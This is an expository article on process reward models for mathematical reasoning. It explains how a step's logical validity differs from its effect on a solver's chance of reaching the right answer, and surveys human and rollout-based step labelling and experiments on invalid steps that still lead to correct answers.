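# When a reasoning step's validity and its chance of leading to the right answer come apart

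## What the two properties are and how each is labelled

A language model solving a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning step by step before it gives an answer. Since about 2022, researchers have scored these steps as well as the answers. They use the scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem and as feedback in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that receive higher numerical rewards. A model trained to score steps is called a *process reward model*. The older alternative is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer.

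Researchers have scored a line of reasoning either by whether it is correct or by how often the solver gets the right answer after writing it. In mathematics the two measures mostly agree, because a wrong equation tends to make everything computed from it wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, expected them to agree more closely in mathematics than in other domains for this reason.

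They are still separate properties, and the researchers who build these scores disagree about which one to measure. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether each step was correct, partly because they argue that a model rewarded this way follows reasoning that humans endorse. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reject correctness as the target. They argue that a model may need to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to discovering an answer, so the reward should measure whether a step raises the chance of success.

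### Steps, prefixes and validity

A *step* is one unit of a written solution, usually a line or a paragraph. Its boundaries depend mostly on formatting. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on a new line so that a program could find the boundaries, while other groups split solutions at blank lines. A step may therefore contain several inferences, and one bad inference makes the whole step invalid.

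The *prefix* is the problem together with all the steps written so far. If $x$ is the problem and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ are the steps, the prefix before step $h$ is

$$s_h = (x, a_1, \ldots, a_{h-1}).$$

Appending step $a_h$ to the current prefix gives the next prefix, $s_{h+1}$. The *policy* is the model that writes the steps, viewed as a rule for choosing the next step from a given prefix. This rule is normally random, so the model may write different steps from the same prefix on different attempts. In reinforcement learning, the prefix is called a state and the step an action.

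A step is *valid* if its content is true or follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Validity doesn't depend on the solver, so a correct line of algebra is valid whether a schoolchild or a professional mathematician has to continue from it.

Under "true or follows", a step that reaches a true conclusion can still be invalid if it claims an inference that doesn't hold. Suppose a solver checks a formula for $n=1$ and $n=2$ and writes "so it holds for every $n$". The formula may be true, but by writing "so", the solver claims that it follows from two cases, which cannot support it. That claim is part of the step, so the step is invalid. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of a correct step, which must be logical and follow from what came before. Some other labelling schemes are less strict.

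### Value and progress

The second property needs someone to carry on with the solution. A *completer* is a model that takes a prefix and finishes the solution from there, and each finished attempt is a *rollout*. The *value* of a prefix $s$ under a completer $\mu$ is the probability of success:

$$V^{\mu}(s) = \Pr\big(\mu \text{ reaches the right final answer when it continues from } s\big).$$

A final answer counts as right if it matches the known answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Setlur and colleagues compare the two answers with a text-matching program.

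*Progress* is the change in value from before a step to after it:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = V^{\mu}(s_{h+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_h).$$

This quantity has an older name in reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of the step. Papers in the field often write the value after the step as $Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$, so progress becomes $Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - V^{\mu}(s_h)$. The two formulas are equivalent because taking a step in a written solution only lengthens the prefix.

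Take an invented case. A problem asks for the hundredth term of a sequence, and a solver begins in one of two ways, equally often. Step A derives a correct relation between neighbouring terms, but the calculation that has to follow is long, and the solver finishes it successfully only 30 percent of the time. Step B works out two terms, spots a pattern and declares that the pattern holds throughout. Two cases do not justify that, yet from B the solver reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time. The value before either step is the average of the two:

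$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.45.$$

The valid step, A, therefore lowers the chance of success, with progress of $0.3 - 0.45 = -0.15$, and the invalid step, B, raises it, with progress of $0.6 - 0.45 = +0.15$.

The solver may also write step C, which restates the problem. C is valid because everything in it is true. It changes nothing, so the value after it is still 0.45 and its progress is zero. This is why the starting value stays at 0.45 however often the solver begins with C. Setlur and colleagues use restatement as their standard example of a step that makes no progress.

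Given the same prefixes, a different completer that is good at long calculations might succeed from A 90 percent of the time. From B, where it relies on the pattern as the first completer did, it might succeed 60 percent of the time. If it also chooses between A and B equally often, its starting value is 0.75.

| Step | Valid? | Value after, first solver | Progress, first solver | Value after, better calculator | Progress, better calculator |
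|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct relation, long calculation ahead | yes | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| B: generalisation from two cases | no | 0.60 | +0.15 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| C: restatement of the problem | yes | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A and B are unchanged, but both signs have flipped. The main difference between the two properties is that validity depends only on the step and what came before it, while value and progress also depend on the completer. A claim that a step makes progress must therefore specify the completer. Setlur and colleagues take advantage of this dependence by measuring progress under a *prover*, a completer other than the policy they are training.

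Value and progress can also rank steps differently. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another, from a different prefix, raises it by 0.20, but the harmful step still has the higher value because it started from a more promising position. Ranking by value would therefore keep a step that ranking by progress would reject.

The formula implies that when the completer also chooses the steps, its average progress is zero, because the starting value is already the average over what it will do next. Here, $-0.15$ and $+0.15$ average to zero. It also follows that over a whole solution, the progress of the steps adds up to the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the starting value. A solver who starts at 0.45 and reaches the right answer gains 0.55 in total. If the first step was B, 0.15 of that gain came from an unjustified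 leap.

### How people label steps

Human labelling is meant to capture validity. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with a reference solution and a solution written by a language model. They asked annotators to mark the first step in the model's solution that contained a *major mistake*, if there was one. A step counts as a major mistake if its information is incorrect or if the correct solution can no longer be reached without undoing it.

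The second of these conditions differs slightly from validity, because an annotator who applies it has to judge whether the solution can still be rescued. Read strictly, a true statement rarely fails the condition, since the solver can leave it unused and try something else. The condition matters more for steps that commit the solver to something, such as a choice of variable that cannot express the quantity the problem asks for. Even then, the annotator judges whether any continuation could succeed, whereas value is how often one particular completer does.

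Step A easily passes this test, but Step B is less clear. The instructions don't list the leap to a guessed pattern as a fault. If the pattern is true, the step contains no incorrect information and nothing needs undoing, so an annotator who followed the instructions strictly could accept it.

The group's training labels cover 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. It admitted 21 of 91 candidate annotators after a qualification test, and later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. On the remaining training problems rated by two people, annotators agreed on the first mistaken step 92 percent of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because the group used those same problems to select its annotators.

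Agreement was worse on the solutions used for evaluation, all of which had the right final answer. Two raters gave the same verdict on the whole solution 87 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most solutions are fine; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Uesato and colleagues explain the drop by saying that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a fairly clear mistake, whereas in a solution with a right answer it can be hard to decide whether an intermediate step is wrong. Human judgement is therefore least consistent on the solutions needed to study invalid steps that lead to right answers.

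Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, labelled on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer over another. Each step received one of three labels:

- *Positive*: the step is correct and reasonable.
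- *Negative*: the step is incorrect or unreasonable.
- *Neutral*: the case is ambiguous, for instance because the step is subtly misleading, or is a poor suggestion that is technically still valid.

The appendix on labelling instructions words this differently. It defines a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and limited to computations that a reader can easily verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also moves towards the solution, and every other step is negative. This does not fully agree with the earlier wording, because a valid but misleading suggestion, which was neutral there, could now be negative for not being reasonable.

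Under either wording, the labels depend on more than validity. In the appendix, positive and neutral steps differ only in whether they move towards the solution, which a human estimates without any completer in mind. There, a step is also negative if its arithmetic is too difficult to check at a glance, even if the arithmetic is right. Step C would presumably be neutral. Step A looks positive to a labeller who sees that the relation is useful, even though this solver will usually fail from there. Step B is hard to call "reasonable" and would probably be negative.

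How much of this mixture remains depends on how the neutral labels are later treated. Lightman and colleagues kept the neutral category so that they could decide this later, and their best-performing scoring method counted neutral steps as positive. This removes progress from the label and leaves something closer to plain validity, though it still partly reflects what labellers found reasonable.

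In an early phase that produced about 5 percent of this dataset, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution. The solution then continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. The group reports that solutions built this way often got stuck in an endless run of neutral steps, which were reasonable in themselves but made "frustratingly slow progress" towards an answer. For the main phase, the group switched to labelling whole solutions written in advance.

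When choosing solutions to label, "Let's Verify Step by Step" favored those with a wrong final answer that its current reward model rated highly, because the model must have scored at least one step in them wrongly. Only about 13 percent of the solutions in the main phase reach the correct answer. PRM800K therefore contains many plausible errors that led to a wrong answer, and comparatively few solutions that reach the right answer after an invalid step.

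### Why labelling stops at the first error

In PRM800K's main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this partly because, when there is no easy answer to check, finding the first mistake takes about as much human effort as deciding whether the solution is correct. Stopping there also keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple, because both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and the step labels add only the location of the first error in an incorrect one.

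Uesato and colleagues instead marked the first major mistake and every step after it as incorrect. Each label therefore records whether the whole prefix (all the steps so far) is correct, so a sound step that comes after a major mistake is still labelled incorrect.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) still follows the first-error convention and gives a conceptual reason for it: after an error, the meaning of a correct step may become ambiguous. For example, if a solver writes $x = 5$ when $x$ is 4, and then writes $2x = 10$, the second line follows from the first but is false, so one can defend labelling it either correct or incorrect.

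The convention reduces a labelled solution of $T$ steps to a single number $j$, the position of the first error, with $j = T+1$ if there is none. It discards everything after $j$, so if the solver corrects the mistake two lines later, the correction gets no credit. Under Uesato's version, the correcting step is itself labelled incorrect.

### How rollouts label steps

Human labels are expensive, and from 2024 several groups replaced the annotator with sampling. The idea is to estimate the value of each prefix by finishing the solution many times and counting. The best-known version is Math-Shepherd, by Wang and colleagues (2024). Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, followed it closely at Alibaba, and their recipe runs like this:

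1. Cut the solution into steps, in their case at blank lines.
2. For each step $t$, give the completer the problem and steps 1 to $t$, and sample $K$ rollouts. Zhang and colleagues used $K = 8$.
3. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the known right answer, and compute the share that match, $c_t = (\text{correct rollouts})/K$.
4. Assign the label. A *soft* label is $c_t$ itself. A *hard* label is 1 if $c_t > 0$, so that any single success is enough, and 0 otherwise.
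5. Throw away every step after the first one with label 0.

The procedure requires only a problem with a known answer and a lot of computing. A ten-step solution takes up to eighty completions, and Zhang and colleagues began with about 500,000 problems and six to eight solutions for each. No person reads the solutions, and no part of the procedure inspects the steps.

Uesato and colleagues had already used a similar method in 2022, without the extra sampling. To train their outcome-supervised reward model, they labelled every step of a solution by whether that solution reached the right answer. This amounts to using the rest of the solution as a single rollout from each prefix. They noted that a policy maximising this model's score picks steps for their estimated chance of eventually reaching the right answer, whereas one maximising the human-supervised score picks steps that keep the reasoning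 free of mistakes.

The soft label is simply a noisy estimate of value. The hard label is harder to interpret because it looks like a judgement of correctness. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) supports that reading by arguing that, in logical reasoning, a prefix should count as correct if any rollout from it reaches the right answer, leaving aside false positives. This relies on the idea that a real error would block every route to the right answer. The argument fails when the completer ignores the error, repairs it or gets lucky, and also when the completer is too weak to finish from a sound prefix, which is why rollout labels and human labels disagree as often as they do.

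In the running example with $K = 8$, a step gets a hard label of 0 only if all eight rollouts fail, which happens with probability $(1-V)^8$, where $V$ is the value after the step.

- For A, that is $0.7^8 \approx 0.058$.
- For B, it is $0.4^8 \approx 0.0007$.
- For C, it is $0.55^8 \approx 0.008$.

So all three steps are nearly always labelled correct, including the invalid one, and the valid step A is the most likely to be marked wrong. The hard label in effect tests whether a prefix's value exceeds a low threshold. With eight rollouts, a prefix with a value of only about 0.08 has an even chance of passing. Raising $K$ lowers the threshold, so fewer valid steps are marked wrong because the completer is weak, but more invalid steps are marked correct.

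Soft labels preserve the difference between A and B, but with noise. With eight rollouts each, A's label averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.16, and B's averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, so A will sometimes get a higher label than B.

#### Finding the first error by halving

Luo and colleagues, at Google, saw that the step-by-step procedure wastes most of its rollouts if the goal is only to find the first error. They take a solution with a wrong answer and run rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, they treat the first half as correct and look for the error in the second half. If none succeeds, the error is very likely in the first half. They then halve the suspect part and repeat until a single step is left. For a solution of $M$ steps with $k$ rollouts per test, this reduces the number of completions from the order of $kM$ to the order of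 $k \log M$. An eight-step solution needs about three tests instead of eight.

In the worked illustration, the method runs rollouts after steps 4, 6 and 7, and the shares that succeed are 0.25, 0.5 and 0. It marks step 7 as the first error and the stretches before it as correct, because the shares after steps 4 and 6 are both above zero. The doubling of the estimated value between those two steps doesn't affect where the method locates the error.

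Halving works if success is possible from every prefix up to the error and from none after it. Luo and colleagues state that they assume no false positives or negatives. A solution that goes wrong, recovers and goes wrong again does not meet the condition for halving, and the search may then return the later mistake. The group combined the search with a tree that stores old rollouts for reuse, called the method OmegaPRM, and collected more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

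#### Labelling progress

Progress is measured by subtracting the soft label before a step from the soft label after it. Both labels are estimates, so the difference is noisier than either one. For step B the true difference is 0.15, but with eight rollouts on each side the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.25, so a single progress label of this kind gives little information about the step.

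Setlur and colleagues trained one model on many prefixes, so that errors in individual labels can average out. They also studied how to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prefixes. When the total was small, it was better to cover more prefixes with fewer rollouts each, but when it was larger, it was better to sample more rollouts per prefix to reduce the noise in the labels.

### Which labels are in use now

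Current practice comes from the schemes of 2022 to 2024, whose definitions have lasted better than their procedures. Few recent groups start by hiring annotators, though many still use PRM800K for training or comparison. Rollout labels remain common, but Zhang and colleagues no longer rely on them alone. They add a *judge label*, which a prompted language model assigns to each step, and keep a solution only if the judge and the rollouts place the first error at the same step. This filter keeps about 40 percent of their data.

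Zeng and colleagues rely only on a judge to label steps, in subjects such as law and biology as well as mathematics. The judge sorts steps into good, acceptable and bad, using definitions modelled on those of Lightman and colleagues, and everything after the first bad step is discarded. Because these definitions count irrelevant steps as bad, the labels partly reflect usefulness as well as validity. When the prompt included both the definitions and the known answer, Zeng and colleagues agreed with the judge on 83 percent of the sampled solutions it had passed as fully correct. When they removed both, agreement on those solutions fell to 7 percent.

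Gadetsky and colleagues use the least supervision, with neither step labels nor known answers. They insert a plus or minus mark after each step, measure the probability that a language model assigns to those marks, and train a reward model to favor the error position that makes the marked solution most plausible. They try to locate the first wrong step, which is also what the DeepMind annotators were asked to find in 2022.

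They also warn that "process reward model" has two meanings. Some authors use it for a model that estimates whether a step is correct, and others for one that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name for the first and call the second a *value model*, but the literature has not settled on this. Hard rollout labels make the two easy to confuse because they mark a step as correct or incorrect based on whether rollouts from it reach the right answer.

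## How an invalid step can keep or raise the chance of a right answer

Solvers often reach the right answer after an invalid step. Such cases can support the claim that value stays high after the step, so rollouts from there still succeed. They can also support the separate claim that value is higher after the step than before it, which is called positive progress. A hard rollout label ignores the value before the step, so it cannot show a rise.

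*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) includes a false step that seems to lower value but leaves it well above zero. The problem is to find how many of 50 students can score strictly above the class mean. The answer is 49, since 49 can score 100 while one scores 0. A model got this right in seven of eight attempts. The researchers then had the model continue eight times from the opening of a wrong solution, which included the false claim that half of all scores must lie above the mean. Four continuations reached 49. A hard label would mark this opening as correct, though the estimated value fell from 0.875 to 0.5. With so few rollouts, a drop this large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the false claim made no difference.

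Whether value rises depends on what else the solver might have written. Suppose that from prefix $s_h$ a completer writes step $a$ with probability $p$ and some other step otherwise. If $V_a$ is the value after $a$ and $V_{\text{other}}$ the average value after the alternatives, then $V(s_h) = pV_a + (1-p)V_{\text{other}}$, and the progress of $a$ is

$$V_a - V(s_h) = (1-p)\,(V_a - V_{\text{other}}).$$

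For step B in the running example (the leap from two terms to a general pattern), this gives $0.5 \times (0.60 - 0.30) = 0.15$, as before. An invalid step therefore raises the chance of success exactly when the solver's other options are, on average, less likely to lead to the right answer. This condition is easy to meet when the valid route is hard for the solver, and nearly impossible to meet when the solver almost always succeeds anyway.

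### Later text repairs the error

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example of repair in *Athena*. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution correctly writes $(x+y)(x-y) = 133$, but then factors 133 as $13 \times 10$. A weak completer continues from this error, gets $x = 23/2$ and gives a wrong answer. A strong completer, given the same prefix, writes that $x$ must be a whole number, lists the correct factor pairs, $133 \times 1$ and $19 \times 7$, and gets the right answer, 205.

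The strong completer's success doesn't establish positive progress, because the example contains no success rate from the prefix before the mistake.

A simple calculation suggests that repair alone rarely raises the chance of a right answer above its level before the error. Let $r$ be the probability that the solver repairs the error, and $V_{\text{rep}}$ its chance of success after a repair. If an unrepaired error always leads to a wrong answer, the chance of success after the error is $rV_{\text{rep}}$. A repair normally puts the solver back roughly where it was, so $V_{\text{rep}}$ is close to the chance of success before the error, and multiplying by $r$ makes it smaller. For the chance to rise, the repair has to leave the solver better off than it was before the error. This could happen in the factoring problem if the fractional $x$ led the solver to list all the factor pairs, a step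 it would otherwise have skipped.

There is good evidence that repair keeps value high often enough to affect rollout labels. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrected the step they were labelling, and counted the rollout as a failure if it did. They tried this with seven completers on human-labelled steps from PRM800K, and the hard labels moved closer to the human ones for all seven. In the best case, accuracy rose from 61 to 71 percent. The method can only turn positive labels into negative ones, so most of the labels it changed must have belonged to steps that people had marked wrong. Plenty of disagreement remained, so explicit repair is only part of the explanation.

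In long solutions, a model can still have a chance to repair an error well after making it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by two reasoning models, which often revise their long working. They ran rollouts at intervals along each solution to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and called the solution unrecoverable from the first point after which no estimate exceeded 0.1. Some solutions never reached that point. They contained a mistake, since their answers were wrong, but even near the end a fresh continuation had an estimated chance of success above one in ten. The researchers also warn that when a solution revises earlier work, the step a checker marks as wrong may differ from the step where the solution becomes unrecoverable.

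#### Training on errors and corrections

In the best-known experiment on teaching models to repair mistakes, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024, *Physics of Language Models*) trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others. They did this before reasoning models had made written self-correction common. The typical mistake in these problems is to start defining a quantity before working out everything it depends on.

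Ye and colleagues inserted false starts of this kind into the training solutions, each immediately followed by a marker that cancelled it. At the highest rate, each sentence had a 50 percent chance of being preceded by a false start. They kept the total amount of training text fixed, so models trained on more errors were also trained on fewer problems. On the hardest problems in one test set, models trained on error-free solutions scored 78 percent, while those trained at the highest error rate scored 94 percent.

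When false starts appeared at a rate of 0.2 in the training data, the models cancelled a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so they hadn't learned to make mistakes all the time. They probably benefited from learning how to recover from the mistakes they did make. Resampling a sentence whenever an error detector flagged it helped much less, raising accuracy by about two points on a comparable test.

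The stage at which corrections enter training seems to matter. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained first on error-free solutions did not learn to correct errors through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning worked, but took as much compute as training on corrections from the start. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on inserted errors did not produce self-correction. That study tested inserted errors and the models' own errors separately, a distinction that also matters for the recovery experiments below.

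These results don't measure how an invalid step changes the chance of a right answer. The 78 and 94 percent figures come from two different models, and in the training data the error is always corrected before anything depends on it.

### The error is harmless or cancels out

An invalid step can produce a correct result that later steps don't need to repair. A student who simplifies $16/64$ by striking out the sixes gets $1/4$, which is correct. The step is invalid because it relies on a rule that doesn't work in general (the same rule turns $13/39$ into $1/9$ rather than $1/3$). But anything computed from $1/4$ will be as sound as if the student had divided the numerator and denominator by 16.

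Striking the sixes can also raise the value. Suppose a solver simplifies the fraction correctly 90 percent of the time, always fails otherwise, and has an 80 percent chance of finishing the problem from $1/4$. The value is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ before the step and 0.80 after it. The step makes a little progress because it gets past a place where the solver sometimes makes a mistake. But it could instead lower the value if the solver repeats the bad rule on the next fraction.

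An error can also be harmless because the answer doesn't depend on it. If a solver writes $x = -7$ when $x$ is 7, but the answer depends only on $x^2$, the next line gives 49 either way. The error hardly changes the chance of a right answer, and the step is no improvement on writing $x = 7$.

Cancelling errors can produce much larger rises. Suppose a solver has to compute $12 - 5 + 2$ and writes $12 - 5 = 8$, then $8 + 2 = 9$. Both lines are false, but 9 is the right answer. For a completer that adds reliably and doesn't recheck earlier lines, value falls almost to zero after the first line and climbs almost to one after the second. The second invalid step therefore has progress close to $+1$, but only because of the first. Labelling schemes that stop at the first error omit the second step, so a dataset such as PRM800K can't be used to measure how often errors cancel.

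### What models do with errors that researchers insert

Researchers can create invalid steps by altering a sound solution. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took 7,691 solutions in which the model Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, either by changing a number or operation or by inserting a false claim. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there, collecting 21,238 continuations.

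A language model sorted the continuations into three groups, and those in the first two groups ended in the right answer. The tasks came from GSM8K (grade-school math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Tasks | Accuracy on all questions, no inserted error | Continuation ignored the error | Continuation corrected it in words | Continuation followed it to a wrong answer |
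|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K, the model mostly carried on as if the altered step weren't there. The split between ignoring the error and correcting it is unreliable, because the share of right-answer continuations judged to have ignored the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on how the judge was prompted. Two human annotators read most of the disputed cases as ignoring. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer is much more reliable.

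In this table, about 96, 78 and 59 percent of continuations ended in the right answer. Each figure is higher than the model's accuracy on all questions from the same tasks because Jia and Mu kept only the easier questions that the model had already answered correctly, not because the inserted errors helped. To measure how an inserted error changes the chance of a right answer, one would have to compare these continuations with fresh rollouts from the prefix just before the altered step.

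The same kind of error leads to wrong answers far more often on harder tasks. Altered numbers or operations led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of GSM8K continuations but in 64.5 percent of continuations on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

#### Recovery that the working does not mention

Reasoning models write a long passage of working and then a separate final answer, so they can recover from an error at two points. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an arithmetic error such as $3 + 4 = 6$ into the working of four models. For three versions of DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K problems, in 55 to 78 percent of cases the working ended in a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. In one example, the working concludes that the answer is 20 dollars, but the final answer is 18, which is correct. The working contained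 an explicit correction of the error in fewer than 6 percent of cases.

A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, explicitly corrected errors much more often, in about 43 percent of cases on GSM8K and 82 percent on MATH. How an error stops affecting the answer therefore depends on which model completes the solution, even when the final answers are equally good.

Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to an internal ability to detect errors. Recovery persisted on a new, unpublished problem set, which makes it less likely that memorised answers to public problems fully explain it. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, and when they made the final answer begin by referring to the working. These results make it less likely that the models recovered entirely by ignoring the working and solving the problem again, though a model could still solve part of a problem again from the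 numbers left in its working.

Inserted errors probably make recovery look easier than it usually is. In ordinary GSM8K runs with no inserted error, Phan and colleagues' figures imply that when a model's working ended in a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right only about 5 to 11 percent of the time. These figures exclude mistakes the model corrected before its working ended. A model can correct a planted $3 + 4 = 6$ because it would seldom make that slip itself, whereas its own mistakes are more likely to involve something that is hard for it.

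Models also recover less often when the error is in the answer itself. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), the researchers used the correct conclusion of a model's reasoning as a new first step, then changed the answer in that step by 1 or 10. Accuracy was substantially lower with the wrong answer than with the correct one.

These studies use different baselines, which affects what they can show about progress. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports success after an altered opening as a percentage of success without the alteration. This compares an invalid step with the valid text it replaced, whereas progress compares value after a step with value before it. Suppose value is 0.45 before a step, 0.70 after the original version and 0.60 after an altered one. The altered step looks harmful because its success rate is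 only 86 percent of the original's, yet its progress is $+0.15$.

### The solver guesses or recalls the answer

Step B, the leap to a general pattern, is a guess. A solver may also remember that the answer to a well-known problem is 204 and write "so the answer is 204" after working that doesn't support it. Both inferences are invalid, but either can sharply raise the chance of a right answer.

Deciding to guess and writing down the guess affect value differently. When the solver decides to rely on a pattern, nobody yet knows whether it will succeed, so value rises only if guessing works better for this solver than its other options. When the solver then writes down a specific answer, value moves close to one if the answer is right and close to zero if it is wrong. A right guess therefore has large positive progress even if guessing is a poor strategy on average.

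Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured such rises by estimating value, which they call the *potential*, at many points along solutions to problems from AIME, an American high-school competition. They ran 128 rollouts from each point. In some solutions that ended correctly, value stayed close to zero until very near the end, then rose sharply. They link these late rises almost entirely to guessing, and report that the text sometimes contains an admission of guessing.

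Late rises appeared in 20 percent of correct solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model tested without reasoning training, and in 14 percent of those from Qwen2.5-7B. The rate was 5 to 6 percent for two Llama models, 10 percent for the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B, and zero for Qwen3-32B. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would be right once in a thousand attempts. A model that guesses right more often than that must be using information from the problem or from memory.

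This is the best evidence that value can rise at an unjustified step, because the rollouts cover points before and after the step. It doesn't prove that this happened at any particular step, because nobody labelled the steps for validity. A late rise might also come from a valid calculation that the model often gets wrong but happened to get right.

Bachmann and colleagues also prove that, across solutions that reach the right answer, average value never falls from one point to the next. Selecting successful solutions selects those in which value happened to go up, whatever their steps contain, so the result doesn't show that each step in a correct solution helps. Value rose steadily in at most 45 percent of any model's correct solutions.

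*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) explains why merely stating an answer has such a strong effect. It gave models finished chains of reasoning and separately varied whether the reasoning was sound and whether the last line stated the right answer. A model with 3 billion parameters answered correctly 95 percent of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the last line was right, and one with 8 billion did so 99 percent of the time. When the reasoning was sound but the last line was wrong, their accuracy was 40 and 35 percent.

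A completer will largely copy an answer that is already in the text. If a solver writes the right answer after invalid reasoning, nearly all rollouts from that point will succeed, and the step will get a very high rollout label. The same effect can distort error-injection studies. If the right answer remains in the altered text, a model may appear to have recovered from the error when it has only copied the answer.

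### A wrong attempt supplies information or computation

Setlur and colleagues suggest that an incorrect step could lead to a discovery through trial and error. Suppose a solver must find two consecutive whole numbers whose product is 42, and it writes "the smaller number must be 5". The claim is false, but checking it gives $5 \times 6 = 30$, which is too small, so the solver tries 6 and succeeds. If the solver is bad at solving equations and would otherwise have tried to solve a quadratic, the false claim raised its chance of reaching the right answer.

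The invalid step helps in this example because it leads to a check. The solver could reach the same check without the error by writing "Try 5", which asserts nothing false. An invalid step would be more helpful than its valid counterpart only if the solver were more likely to test a claim it had asserted than one it had proposed.

A wrong attempt is useful only to a solver that can act on the information it supplies, and evidence from language models suggests that it can also make the same error more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small language-model agents, which issue commands to software and read the results. After a command failed, the most likely next output was often the same command, although it had never been the most likely output before the failure. The right command also became more likely, since it usually resembled the failed one, but the gap between them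 moved in favour of the wrong one. The models are small and the tasks aren't mathematics, so the finding is only a warning about the mechanism.

The content of a step may also matter less than the computation it allows. A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each piece of text it produces, so writing more text before the answer gives it more processing. In principle, even a false step could help in this way.

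#### Models trained on traces from the wrong problem

The most striking support comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the training data, each path came after a *trace*, a written record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it.

A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the most promising cell from the list and adds that cell's neighbours, stopping when it reaches the goal. Each operation follows strict rules, so Valmeekam and colleagues could write a program that checks a trace's validity without human judgement. The program replays the trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall or explores a cell that was never on the list.

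They then made a second dataset by shuffling the traces among the problems. Each maze kept its correct path, but the trace before it described a search through a different maze. The table shows results on mazes of the same type as in training. Wilson mazes have no loops, and Searchformer mazes are open and cave-like.

| Traces in training data | Maze type | Paths correct | Correct paths with a valid trace |
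|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wilson | 10.0% | no traces |
| Correct | Wilson | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Shuffled | Wilson | 83.3% | 0% |
| Correct | Searchformer | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Shuffled | Searchformer | 89.1% | 0% |

Models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct traces, and far better than a model trained only on paths. Even models trained on correct traces sometimes found the right path after an invalid trace. In a separate test with Wilson mazes, this happened more often when a maze required a longer search. On the mazes that required the longest searches, only 52 percent of correct paths had a valid trace.

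When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, and it recovered only as they shuffled more. They infer that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. A possible explanation is that a model trained on a mixture cannot distinguish useful traces from useless ones, but the experiment doesn't test this.

These results show that a model can succeed without valid traces, but not that a particular invalid step raised a particular solver's chances. The 10 and 83 percent figures come from different models, each trained to answer in its own format, whereas progress compares two prefixes under one completer. The irrelevant traces may have helped only during training, and not when the model solves a new maze. And the checker marks a whole trace invalid if it contains one illegal operation among hundreds, even if only the legal ones were useful.

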